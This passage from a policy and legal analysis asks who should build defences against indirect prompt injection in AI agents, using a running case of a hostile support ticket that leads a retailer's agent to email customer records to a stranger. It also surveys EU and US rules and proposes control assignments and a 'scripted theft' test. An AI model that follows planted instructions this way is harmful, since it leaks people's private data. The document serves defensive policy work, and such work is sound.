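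A better predictor may be whether the vendor can fix the flaw without removing something customers use. Few people would miss Copilot's ability to send data to an unknown server from inside a sandbox. But customers do use Copilot to write in Word documents, and they want an AI browser to click on pages while signed in. Users of Anthropic's extensions and GitHub's server had also deliberately asked for the access that the attacker used. Ownership still matters because it determines whether anyone can make the change, but it doesn't reduce what customers would lose.

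A vendor's fix, even a fast one, protects only the product that the vendor changed. Ben Naim points out that an attack on a vendor's assistant will usually work just as well on an agent that a company has built for itself, and that nobody will send that company a patch. The developer of the retailer's support agent, for example, could read about all three ReLeak attacks and would still have to find every route by which its own agent can send data out.

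## Whom do security standards and laws bind today?

Nobody will send the retailer's developer a patch, so the support agent will have a barrier between untrusted content and privileged actions only if the developer chooses to build one or is required to. The industry's responsibility tables are voluntary, but standards bodies, security agencies and legislatures have written rules with more authority, some of which are law. None of these rules expressly requires this separation, but several come close, and they apply to different companies.

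### A European standard for AI security

ETSI, one of Europe's official standards bodies, adopted EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), in December 2025. The standard's thirteen principles range from staff training to the disposal of old models. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standards. Companies can still choose whether to follow it, unless a law or a customer's contract requires conformity. Those that claim conformity must meet the requirements marked "shall".

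ETSI addresses its provisions to roles, four of which matter for the support agent.

| ETSI's role | Who holds it | In the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anyone who creates or adapts an AI model or system | The model provider and the application developer |
| System Operator | Anyone who deploys or maintains a model and system, including under contract for others | The retailer |
| Data Custodian | Anyone who controls permissions for the system's data, or the data's integrity | The retailer, and perhaps the ticketing company |
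| End-user | Employees and consumers who use the system | The support worker |

A company that spends billions training a model and a two-person firm that connects the model to a mailbox are both Developers. Agent platforms have no role of their own, but one could count as a Developer because it creates part of a system, or as a System Operator because it runs the system for others. MCP's maintainers don't fit any role because a protocol is neither a model nor a system.

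Provision 5.1.2-2 requires Developers and System Operators to ensure that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". ETSI defines such an attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, which covers the hostile ticket. ETSI does not specify how much resistance is enough, so a developer that had chosen a resistant model and added a filter could reasonably claim to have met the provision. If "withstand" meant that no ticket could ever cause the theft, a company would need something like the separation barrier to comply.

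Provision 5.1.2-6 requires that an AI system's permissions on other systems be necessary for its function and assessed for risk. The support agent needs to look up customers and send email, so it can have both permissions and still comply. The provision doesn't cover whether the agent should keep them after reading untrusted text.

When Developers can't resolve a threat, Provision 5.1.3-2 requires them to tell System Operators, who must then tell End-users. For prompt injection, the last person warned is the support worker, who can't change the software. The model provider and the application developer are both Developers, so the provision doesn't clearly require the provider to warn the application developer. It uses only "should" for recommending what to do about the threat.

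ETSI also lets System Operators weigh the cost of a control against their own tolerance for risk. This is normal in security management, but it means the retailer decides how much risk to accept with other people's data.

### The guide and the missing test

A guide from ETSI (2025) applies each provision of an earlier version of the standard to four imaginary products, including a chatbot and a platform for language models. The provisions in that version are nearly the same. On permissions, the guide warns that an attacker can coerce an AI system into taking actions. It suggests listing every integration with its permissions, asking a security specialist what harm the integrations could do, and considering what happens if the system uses them in the wrong order.

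A specialist who saw customer lookup and outgoing email on the same list would probably notice the theft. However, the guide recommends least privilege, which means giving the system only the access it needs. It doesn't recommend a rule that makes the system's permitted actions depend on what it has read.

The guide's advice on prompt injection itself is weaker. For the chatbot, it recommends input validation, which can't reliably recognise an attack in ordinary English. If an application that summarises documents remains vulnerable, the guide recommends telling operators so that they can add measures such as checks on PDF files. Its example risk ranking rates indirect prompt injection as a high risk for a recruitment tool but a low one for summarising internal documents. The low rating looks optimistic after Måløy's attack on Copilot in Word.

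ETSI has planned a document, TS 104 216, on how to assess whether a product conforms to the standard, but it was still in development in January 2026, according to Wired-Gov. Without an agreed test, two assessors could disagree about whether the same agent "withstands" attacks. Wired-Gov also reported that the British government would update its voluntary code for AI security to match the standard.

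A speaker at an October conference presented the standard as a baseline for agentic AI, according to the conference programme (ETSI, 2026). The standard's introduction mentions indirect prompt injection, but none of its provisions deals specifically with tool calls.

### Advice from six security agencies

In May 2026, six security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued joint guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance is advice, and there is no penalty for ignoring it. The agencies address developers, vendors and operators, and say which of them each part mainly concerns.

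| Stage | Mainly for | Advice closest to the separation requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Designing | Developers | Rank instructions by source, define control flows explicitly, separate agents by function |
| Developing | Developers and vendors | Filter for injections, define separate "Reader" and "Actuator" roles, restrict tools to an approved list |
| Deploying | Vendors and operators | Set constraints that agents can't override, make agents stop and escalate when uncertain |
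| Operating | Vendors and operators | Require human approval before high-impact actions, check tools' responses for unsafe instructions |

The "Reader" and "Actuator" roles resemble the design in which the model that reads the ticket has no tools. The agencies recommend clear boundaries between the roles but don't specify what may cross them, so an ordinary summary could still carry the stranger's instructions from the Reader to the Actuator.

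The human approval rule fully meets the separation requirement for the actions it covers. The agencies also want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Their examples of such actions include deleting critical records and network egress (sending data out of a network). An operator could interpret network egress to include email to strangers, but could also decide that a support reply is routine and let the agent send it without approval.

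In one of the agencies' scenarios, an agent handles support tickets. An attacker compromises a scheduling tool from another company, and the agent keeps relying on permissions that it checked only at start-up. The agencies recommend checking permission at each request. That would help against the compromised tool but not against the hostile ticket, which leads only to requests the agent has permission to make.

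The most restrictive advice, near the start, is that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A retailer that followed this wouldn't connect an agent to its customer table, so the agent would have no customer data for an attacker to steal. Few retailers are likely to follow it, since companies buy support agents mainly to handle customers' cases.

The agencies recommend clearly assigning responsibility for errors, but let each organisation decide who is responsible. Where a row in the table lists two audiences, neither is accountable. Vendors could wait for operators to add an approval step, while operators assume the product already has one.

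National agencies have continued to publish advice. In August, Britain's NCSC called for sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). At the end of October, the French agency ANSSI published *Sécuriser un système IA agentique*, a guide aimed first at security chiefs, architects and other specialists. Solo developers with no security staff are unlikely to read either.

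### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST, the American standards institute, publishes a catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53. An *overlay* selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. In August 2025 NIST proposed five overlays for AI, including one for single agents, one for systems of several agents and one for AI developers.

NIST renamed its project web page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* in October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". At that time, the page had the original concept paper and an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, but no draft overlay for agents.

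A finished agent overlay could matter more than most advice because federal agencies have to use the SP 800-53 catalogue and pass many of its controls on to suppliers through procurement. Private companies could ignore an overlay unless they wanted to sell to the government. NIST could define a control that depends on what an agent has read, but it has not yet published one.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

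The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is a binding law that puts most of its duties on manufacturers of "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under their own name, even for free. Most duties apply from 11 December 2027. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) still listed that date in September.

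Manufacturers will have to assess their products' security risks, ship the products with secure defaults and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, limit their attack surface, and handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period. The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" and calls it exploitable if an attacker could effectively use it under practical conditions.

Read literally, that could describe any agent whose model sometimes follows planted text, and no manufacturer could sell one. Regulators are unlikely to read it that way, because the Act ties its requirements to the manufacturer's risk assessment. A narrower reading would treat the route from the injection to the harm as the vulnerability, much as Microsoft does when it issues a CVE for Copilot. A manufacturer that knew a stranger's text could make its agent email private records would then have to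 close that route. This would nearly amount to requiring separation, but no court has yet tested this interpretation.

The law firm CMS writes that the vulnerability typically arises when a model is integrated into a product, not within the model itself, because using a model to process emails or web pages exposes it to prompt injection. CMS also warns that an update by the model provider can change a product's security assumptions overnight. The manufacturer would therefore be responsible for a component that another company can change.

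### When is an agent a product?

The Act treats software that runs on a manufacturer's servers as part of the product only if the manufacturer is responsible for its design and the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it. Claude Desktop is an installed application that depends on a model Anthropic designed and runs, so the model would probably count as part of the product. But when Anthropic sells access to the same model to the developer of the support agent, the Act probably doesn't apply, because the service isn't part of any Anthropic product.

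The support agent runs in a browser tab. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), software that customers use only over the internet, without installing anything, may fall outside the Act. The same would apply to a hosted agent platform that isn't part of its maker's own product. Another EU law, NIS2, applies to medium-sized and larger cloud service providers, but it regulates how they manage risk across the organisation. A two-person company that offers the support agent as a website could fall outside both laws.

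The EU Cyber Resilience Act lists browsers and operating systems as important products, which face stricter assessment. The agent built into Chrome is therefore likely to face product-security rules that a hosted agent doing the same work may avoid. ETSI began the approval process for 17 standards supporting the Act in August (Poireault, 2026, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*).

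According to the Jones Day (2026) summary of the European Commission's guidance on the Act, published in July, the guidance isn't binding, but authorities will probably look to it. The consultancy Thomas Murray points out that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act covers.

### Free servers and open-source stewards

Manufacturers must exercise due diligence so that third-party components don't compromise their product's security. This duty, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER II*, also covers free and open-source components that nobody sells. A company that builds an MCP server into its agent would have to examine the server first.

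With MCP, however, users often add servers themselves. If the retailer connects its agent to a stranger's translation server a year after buying the agent, the agent's manufacturer hasn't integrated that server. The manufacturer's risk assessment should still cover this use, since it is reasonably foreseeable and MCP is designed to make it easy. But the Act doesn't require the manufacturer to vet each server, and could hardly do so.

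The translation server's author probably has no duties under the Act, which doesn't treat supplying open-source software as commercial if the author doesn't make money from it. A company that gives away an MCP server to attract customers to its paid ticketing service is probably a manufacturer if customers download the server, because the European Union lists providing a software platform through which a manufacturer earns money from other services as one sign of commercial activity. If the company hosts the server instead, the distinction between products and services applies again.

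The Act also creates a role for the *open-source software steward*, an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use. The Linux Foundation body that now looks after MCP could qualify as steward of the development kits, which are software, but not of the written specification. A steward must have a security policy and cooperate with regulators, but regulators can't fine it for any infringement. The body might therefore need a procedure for handling a report like OX's about unsafe commands, but the Act wouldn't clearly oblige it to change the default.

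Some reporting duties already apply. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning that an attacker is exploiting a vulnerability in their product. According to Jones Day, this includes products already on sale. But the duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability. Vulnerabilities that only researchers have exploited, like those in ReLeak, wouldn't have to be reported, however serious.

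### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, describes the attack more closely but covers fewer systems. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the protections must address inputs designed to make a model err. A system counts as high-risk if it is intended for a listed use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or serves as a safety component in certain regulated products.

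David C's recruiter, whose system reads a CV with a hidden instruction, would be using a high-risk system, and Article 15 fits that attack well. Answering questions about parcels isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 15 normally wouldn't apply to the retailer's agent, even though a successful injection could expose every customer's records.

The duty falls on the *provider*, who develops the high-risk system, or has it developed, and puts their own name on it. The company that uses the system is a *deployer*, with lighter duties. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A retailer that adapted its support agent to screen job applicants could become a provider this way.

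Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies components, tools or services for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. An agent platform used in a recruitment product would be one of these suppliers, so its customer could insist that it explain where to put the barrier between untrusted content and privileged actions. The duty doesn't apply to people who publish tools under a free and open-source licence, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model, so the author of an open-source MCP server is exempt here too.

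These high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, by up to sixteen months for listed uses such as recruitment.

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers of models like GPT or Claude must give the companies that build on them enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limits. Measured rates of successful injection would fit in this documentation, but the Act doesn't specifically require them. Providers of the most capable models must also assess systemic risks and secure the models themselves, which mainly means protecting them from theft and tampering.

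A voluntary code explains how providers can meet these duties. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the part of the code that divides responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The code assigns these responsibilities to the provider's own managers and staff, and none to the application developer or the agent platform.

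### Who pays after the damage?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable to pay compensation for damage from defective products, without proof of fault. It applies, through the national laws that implement it, to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, so models and agent platforms are no longer excluded just because they are hosted. The maker of a defective component can be liable along with the manufacturer that built it into a product.

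Free and open-source software is exempt if its author supplies it outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product and it causes damage, the company may have to pay, but the author doesn't.

Suppose a consumer's AI assistant reads a hostile web page and deletes her family photographs. The Directive covers the destruction of data that she doesn't use for professional purposes, and the manufacturer can't reduce what it owes her by blaming the attacker. A breach of mandatory safety rules can also lead a court to presume that a product was defective, so the Cyber Resilience Act may eventually help people like her win their claims.

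The theft from the retailer probably wouldn't lead to such a claim. Only individuals can claim under the Directive, so the retailer can't recover its own losses. The customers whose records leaked are individuals, but the Directive doesn't provide compensation for a privacy infringement alone.

They would have to rely on the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, which does allow compensation for such harm. It requires both the retailer, which decides how to use the data, and the companies that process the data on its behalf, usually including the agent platform and the model's host, to provide security appropriate to the risk. The GDPR therefore probably applies to the support agent more directly than any of the newer laws, but it doesn't specify what "appropriate" means for an agent that reads strangers' text.

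| EU law | Hosted model | Agent platform | Free MCP server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Probably only as part of its maker's own product | Yes if customers install it, probably not if it is purely a service | No if open-source and unmonetised, probably yes if a company distributes it to sell something else |
| AI Act | Yes, with documentation duties | Mainly when it supplies or provides a high-risk system | Exempt from the supplier duty if open-source |
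| Product Liability Directive | Yes | Yes | No if open-source and supplied non-commercially |

### American law

The United States has no general federal law on the security of software products comparable to the Cyber Resilience Act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices, and for years it has used that power against companies with careless data security. It could do the same after a prompt injection attack, particularly if the company had promised customers that its agent was safe. The standard is reasonable security, which the FTC and the courts define case by case.

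American rules tend to hold the company that has the data responsible. The banking regulator fined Capital One, for example. In California, consumers can sue a larger business if it failed to maintain reasonable security and thieves took certain kinds of unencrypted personal information. After the hostile ticket, regulators and consumers would both act against the retailer first.

The retailer could then try to recover its losses from its suppliers, but American courts often refuse to let a business sue for negligence when it has lost only money. They expect companies to divide that risk by contract.

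### What the contracts do

In their standard terms, suppliers of software and online services commonly provide the product "as is", exclude indirect losses and limit damages to roughly what the customer paid in a year. Suppose the retailer pays a supplier $6,000 a year, and the theft costs the retailer $400,000 in investigation, customer notices and legal claims. Under such a limit, the retailer would bear at least $394,000 of that cost even if it proved the supplier was at fault.

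Vendors' documentation, such as Atlassian's note on MCP and Amazon's advice on Bedrock, is consistent with this. These documents aren't necessarily contract terms, but in a dispute a vendor could cite them to show that it warned the customer.

A bank or government department can negotiate better terms, using some wording from the standards. ETSI recommends that contracts with cloud operators support compliance with its infrastructure provisions, and that suppliers help users during a security incident as agreed in their contracts. A large customer could go further and write the separation requirement into its contract, with a test and a penalty. A small retailer usually has to accept the standard terms. Users of a free MCP server may have nothing to negotiate, since open-source licences generally disclaim all liability.

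European law places some limits on these contract terms. A manufacturer can't use a contract to avoid its liability to an injured person under the Product Liability Directive or its duties to regulators under the Cyber Resilience Act. Neither law helps a retailer that wants its supplier to cover a business loss.

| Instrument | Addressee | Force | Relevance to separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Developers and System Operators, for the provisions on attacks and permissions | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it | Resistance to attack, necessary permissions and warnings, but no rule linking what an agent reads to what it does |
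| Five Eyes guidance | Developers, vendors and operators | Voluntary | Human approval meets the requirement for high-impact actions |
| NIST overlays for agents | Not settled, as no draft existed in October 2026 | Voluntary for private companies | None yet |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers, with light duties for open-source stewards | Binding, mostly from December 2027 | Could require it, if a route from injection to harm counts as an exploitable vulnerability |
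| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Binding law, with a delay proposed for these duties | Resistance to manipulated inputs, but only for high-risk systems |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Model providers | Binding since August 2025, with a voluntary code | Documentation that could include failure rates |
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers of products and components | Binding through national law, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Compensates some harm to individuals, but not a privacy breach alone |
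| GDPR | Organisations that decide how to use personal data, and those that process it for them | Binding | "Appropriate" security for personal data |
| American law | Mostly the company that holds the data | Binding | Reasonable security, judged case by case |
| Supply contracts | The parties that sign them | Binding on those parties | Usually leave the loss with the customer, but can require separation if the customer has the bargaining power |

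## By what principle should the duty be assigned, and what does it give for one agent?

Existing rules bind different companies and follow no common principle. Writers on law and economics have suggested more deliberate principles, which would assign the duty to whichever party can avoid the harm at the lowest cost, has control, knows the most, or is the last to accept an input before it does harm. For the support agent, these principles don't all assign the duty to the same company.

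### The cheapest way to avoid the harm

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for negligence, B < PL. A party is negligent if it didn't take a precaution that would have cost it less (B) than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L). A court that uses the formula has to estimate all three.

Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish translation of a *Yale Law Journal* article, proposed an easier question for the court. It decides only which party was best placed to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the result. That party, the *cheapest cost avoider*, pays for the accident whether or not it was careless, so it has a reason to take every precaution worth taking.

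They illustrate what can go wrong otherwise with a $100 accident that the injurer could prevent for $5 and the victim for $50. Under the traditional rule, a victim who carelessly failed to prevent the accident gets no compensation. An injurer who knows this can save the $5 and leave the victim to spend $50. This prevents the accident but costs $45 more than necessary. Vendors' standard terms can create the same problem with agents. If the retailer bears nearly all the loss from a theft, an agent platform that could add a check cheaply has little reason to do so, and the retailer has to pay someone to build one.

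In principle the retailer could pay the platform to add the check. Calabresi defined the cheapest cost avoider as the party that would be most worth bribing if the loss had first fallen on somebody at random. But a small retailer can't negotiate with a large platform, and thousands of small retailers can't easily organize to do it together. Easterly, in *Keynote by CISA Director Jen Easterly*, similarly described American policy as moving the burden of cybersecurity away from those least able to manage it, such as small businesses.

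Calabresi and Hirschoff admit in a footnote that the party best placed to judge a risk isn't always the one best placed to act on it, and that a court must then weigh one advantage against the other. This problem nearly always arises with agents. The retailer knows which records are sensitive, but the platform has the software that can stop the email.

Courts have used the idea in simpler cases. Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, describe a 2003 judgment from Venice about a girl who fell against the glass wall of a school gym. The court held the education authorities liable, partly because they could control the risk and invest in reducing it, whereas the girl could have avoided it only by skipping the class. A customer whose details leak through the support agent is in much the same position, since she could have avoided the leak only by shopping somewhere else.

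### Control, knowledge and acceptance

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes assigning liability according to control. A register would record who controls each layer of an AI system, from the computers to the records of what the system did, and that party would be liable for failures in the layer. This works well when a layer fails. In the theft from the retailer, however, the database and mail services both did what they should for an account with valid credentials, so there would be no failed layer to look up in the register.

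*Delegation Rights* (2026) divides responsibility by conduct instead. The agent's provider is responsible for actions outside the scope the user authorised and for missing logs. The service where the agent signs in is responsible for negligent login security. The account holder is responsible for knowingly overriding a required warning. This is closer to what the support agent's case requires, but somebody still has to write down the scope, because if the retailer authorised the agent to "send email", the theft was within scope.

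Knowledge is a weaker guide to who should hold the whole duty, because nobody in the chain has a complete picture. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that users know best how they will use a system but may be unaware of limitations that companies earlier in the chain discovered or created. What each party knows can still determine whom it must inform.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, takes a less familiar approach. He starts from Promise Theory, a way of describing systems made of independent parts, in which no part can make a promise on another's behalf. From this he derives the *Downstream Principle*: whoever receives something decides whether to accept it, and is responsible for that decision. Applied to the hostile ticket, it works like this:

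1. The model provider's service accepts the sequence containing the ticket, and is responsible for responding to it.
2. The agent software receives the model's request to send the records. It could refuse, so it is responsible for going ahead, however bad the model's suggestion was.
3. The mail service receives the agent's request, and is responsible for allowing it.
4. The agent's owner has ultimate responsibility for the agent, and the end user for having used the whole chain.

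Step 2 is the most useful part. Burgess treats the model's output as a recommendation that other software may reject, which is also the idea behind the separation requirement. But his "AI agent" is a single component that combines the work of the agent platform and the application developer, so we can't use the principle to decide which of them should have the duty.

The principle also depends on the receiver being able to refuse, and a retailer whose platform has no approval step can refuse only by giving up the agent. Burgess thinks that a user who accepts a provider's terms takes on responsibility for safe use, except for serious bugs. That would give the retailer the same responsibility it already has under standard contracts. He doesn't expect tracing to give a neat answer, and thinks most incidents will require a compromise between several parties.

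### Total effort, weakest link or best shot

How the parties' efforts combine also matters. The economist Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, models a system whose chance of working, *P*(*F*), depends on the combined effort *F*. Party *i* puts in effort *x*ᵢ at a cost of *c*ᵢ per unit, and gains *v*ᵢ if the system works. Its expected payoff is

*P*(*F*)*v*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ.

He compares three ways of combining effort, using the walls of a city as his picture.

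| Type | Combined effort *F* | The city's defence | Result if each party decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | *x*₁ + *x*₂ | One wall, as strong as the builders' work added together | The party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does everything |
| Weakest link | The smaller of *x*₁ and *x*₂ | One wall, as good as its lowest point | The party with the lowest ratio sets the level |
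| Best shot | The larger of *x*₁ and *x*₂ | Several walls, of which only the highest matters | The party with the highest ratio does everything |

Under total effort or best shot, the wrong party may do the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theft would cost the retailer 400 and the platform 10, and that a unit of effort costs the retailer 4 and the platform 1. The retailer's ratio of loss to cost is 100 and the platform's is 10, so the retailer does everything, although the platform could do the same work at a quarter of the cost. Varian's remedy for total effort is to fine the party with the lower costs the amount everyone else loses. The platform then has 410 at stake instead of 10.

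Separation combines all three types. Training and filters resemble total effort, because each lowers the odds that a hostile ticket works. A barrier on a single route out is a best shot. If the platform reliably holds the email, it doesn't matter that the filter missed the ticket or that the model tried to send it. Several routes together are a weakest link, because an attacker can choose one without a barrier. In the ReLeak attacks on Copilot, for example, a perfect check on any one of the three routes would not have blocked the other two.

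It therefore makes sense for one party to build the barrier on a single route. The weakest-link part needs a different rule. If the platform had to repay the retailer after every theft, the retailer would have no financial reason to decide carefully who may receive its records, and a barrier that enforces careless rules lets thefts through. Varian notes that making the cheapest avoider bear all the liability is correct only in special circumstances, such as total effort.

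For a weakest link he recommends a negligence rule. A court sets a standard of care, *x**, and a party pays the other's loss only if it fell short. If party 2 meets the standard and party 1 doesn't, an extra unit of effort changes party 1's payoff by

(*v*₁ + *v*₂)*P*′(*x*₁) − *c*₁.

Here *P*′ is the gain in reliability from a little more effort, which shrinks as effort rises. At the socially best level, (*v*₁ + *v*₂)*P*′(*x**) equals *c*₁ + *c*₂. Below that level, *P*′ is larger, so an extra unit of effort is worth more than *c*₂ to party 1, which keeps adding effort until it reaches the standard. For the support agent, this means giving each party a definite task and penalising whoever neglects theirs.

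Varian also finds that weakest-link systems become less reliable as more parties with different costs join, because the party with the highest costs determines the reliability of the whole system. Seven kinds of party handle the hostile ticket, so it helps to keep the smaller parties' tasks easy.

### Many builders or a few?

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that some risks are better handled once, in the model, than by having every developer build overlapping safeguards. Its examples are prohibited content and the reproduction of sensitive training data. Separation can't be left to the model, but for the same reason it might be better to build it once, in the platform, than to have every developer build it.

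Let *N* be the number of developers, *b* the cost of building a barrier for one agent, *K* the number of platforms, *p* the cost of building a barrier into one platform, and *c* the cost of configuring it for one agent. If every developer builds a barrier, the total is *Nb*. If the platforms build and the developers configure, it is *Kp* + *Nc*. The platforms' way is cheaper when

*Kp* < *N*(*b* − *c*).

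All the numbers below are invented. In this example, an agent without a working barrier causes $100,000 of harm on average, and home-made barriers have a serious gap more often than platforms' barriers do.

| Cost (invented figures) | Each of 2,000 developers builds | Five platforms build, 2,000 developers configure |
|---|---|---|
| Building | 2,000 × $60,000 = $120 million | 5 × $4 million = $20 million |
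| Configuring | Included above | 2,000 × $8,000 = $16 million |
| Harm through serious gaps | 20% of agents, $40 million | 5% of agents, $10 million |
| Total | $160 million | $46 million |

This result is most likely to reverse if configuring is expensive. Suppose developers misconfigure so often that a fifth of agents have a serious gap either way. The harm is then the same in both columns, and the platforms' way loses its advantage once configuring costs more than $50,000 per agent. That cost seems unlikely for a support agent, whose most important rule is that a customer's details go only to that customer. It is more plausible for an agent that handles confidential deals at a law firm, where working out who may see which document could be most of the job. If configuring costs $8,000 and the harm is still equal, the platforms' way also needs at least 385 developers to pay off.

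Agents that run on the same platform share its flaws. If the five platforms are the same size, a flaw in one exposes 400 agents at once, and an attacker can use the same method on all of them. This makes the failure worse, but the two totals would be equal only if the average harm per exposed agent rose from $100,000 to $1.24 million.

The cheaper arrangement may not happen by itself. Each platform would need $10,000 from each of its 400 customers to recover its costs, so a developer would pay $18,000 including configuration. The barrier prevents $95,000 of expected harm, but a developer that bears only a tenth of that harm would save $9,500 and won't buy it. The developer would have to bear about 19% of the harm for the purchase to be worthwhile. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the same problem with checking AI systems generally. Whoever deploys a system pays the full cost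 of checking it but gets only a small share of the benefit, and checks less as its share of the losses falls.

Real cost figures are hard to find. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) measured the cost of running models in several agent designs, and found that every added design was worth its extra running cost at the levels of liability it considered. But it didn't count integration, maintenance, human review or the correct results that a check blocks, which make up most of the costs in this comparison.

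### The support agent, control by control

The four principles conflict less when the duty is broken into tasks. Cost is a good guide to who should provide a safeguard, and knowledge is a good guide to who should configure it and who should disclose its limits. Burgess's principle suits verification, because whoever relies on a safeguard has a reason to check it. Control determines who must answer when something is missing.

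SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) says that an accountability model for agents must also settle who can prove what happened, so each control needs evidence. The table covers a case in which a software firm built the support agent for the retailer, using a hosted agent platform and a rented model.

| Control | Provides it and answers for it | Configures it | Verifies it | Discloses | Evidence |
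|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to injection | Model provider | Developer, by choosing the model and settings | Outside tester | Model provider: failure rates and changes | Rates for similar tasks, with the number of attempts |
| Source labels on tickets | Ticketing company | Retailer, by saying which forms are public | Platform | Ticketing company: which fields outsiders can write | A test ticket arrives with its label |
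| Check before privileged actions | Agent platform | Developer, by marking tools that need no check | Outside tester | Platform: which actions the check misses | A scripted theft fails and a legitimate reply succeeds |
| Narrow credentials | Each tool operator, for its own service | Developer | Retailer or its tester | Operator: what each credential allows | A lookup of another customer's order fails |
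| Coverage of every route out | Developer | Developer | Outside tester | Developer: the full list of routes | A test result for each route since the last change |
| Rules on records and recipients | Retailer | Developer, by entering them in the platform | Retailer, with sample tickets | Retailer: any exceptions | Signed rules and a dated log of changes |
| Approval requests | Agent platform | Retailer, by choosing who approves | Developer | Platform: anything the screen leaves out | A record of the recipient and attachments shown, and the reply |

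The scripted theft is the most important test. The tester replaces the model with a short program that always tries to email the records to a stranger. If the records go out, the model's judgement was the only barrier. The tester needs no skill at writing injections, the result is a yes or no, and the test is easy to repeat after each update. It also has to include legitimate replies, because otherwise a platform could pass by blocking everything.

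The row on labels is the least realistic today because MCP has no standard way to carry them. Until it does, the platform can treat all tool output as untrusted unless the developer has marked the source as closed to outsiders.

A small retailer that can't test the platform can reasonably rely on an outside tester's report. It should still try a few sample tickets against its own rules, since nobody else knows what the right result is.

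### Tracing one theft

CoSAI recommends that agents log each tool call with its parameters, each human override and each attempt to cross a boundary. Suppose a hostile ticket succeeds despite all the controls, and investigators have these logs.

1. The ticketing company's log shows that it labelled the ticket as outside text.
2. The model asked to send the records. Its provider had published a failure rate for this kind of task, so the developer knew that this could happen.
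3. The platform's log shows that the records left through a newsletter tool, which the developer had added in the spring.
4. The platform checks every tool by default. The developer had exempted this one, describing it as a tool for drafting newsletters, although it could also send them.
5. The developer's list of routes out doesn't include the tool, and there is no test result for it.

The developer is therefore responsible for the theft. The platform would be responsible instead if it had lost the ticket's label while condensing a long session, because the check is the platform's job. The retailer would be responsible if it had seen a warning and still allowed the agent to write to any address.

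The retailer still owes its customers whatever data-protection law requires, but it can now name a specific task that the developer neglected. That gives it a much better claim than a general complaint that the agent was insecure.

### One supplier, or none

Suppose instead that one company trains the model, wrote the support agent, and runs the platform and the ticketing, database and mail services. It is responsible for every row except the retailer's rules. CoSAI similarly makes customers of finished software responsible for business rules and configuration. A lost label is then a problem between two of the company's teams, and the company can tell them to fix it.

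But this company has no suppliers or partners with a reason to check its work. In the divided version, the platform would notice if the ticketing company stopped sending labels. Here, only the company's own staff might notice, and they might not tell the retailer. Outside tests therefore matter more. The scripted theft test works just as well on an integrated product if the company lets testers replace the model's output.

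At the other extreme, the retailer's technician downloads an open-weight model, a free agent program and an MCP server that a volunteer wrote, and runs them all on the retailer's own machines. According to the 2023 US cybersecurity strategy, as quoted in Tidelift's *The U.S. National Cybersecurity Strategy and what it means*, responsibility should fall on neither end users nor the open-source developer of a component. The retailer should count as more than an end user, because it chose the parts, put them together and uses them to make money. Otherwise, nobody would be responsible. It has taken on the application developer's and the platform's tasks as well as its own. If it paid a contractor to build the system, the contractor takes the developer's tasks.

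A private person who does the same at home is a harder case. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents, notes that the EU AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. Yet her agent may be able to read years of letters from friends who never agreed to this. Rules for companies don't apply to her, and few people would want inspectors checking what she runs on her laptop. The maintainers of the free agent program can help most by turning the check on by default, so that she would have to remove it deliberately, but the law mostly leaves this choice to them.

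### Three draft clauses

Each draft below could go into a contract or a regulation, and each assigns its duty to one party so that nobody can wait for somebody else to act. "Untrusted content" and "privileged action" mean the same as in the separation requirement.

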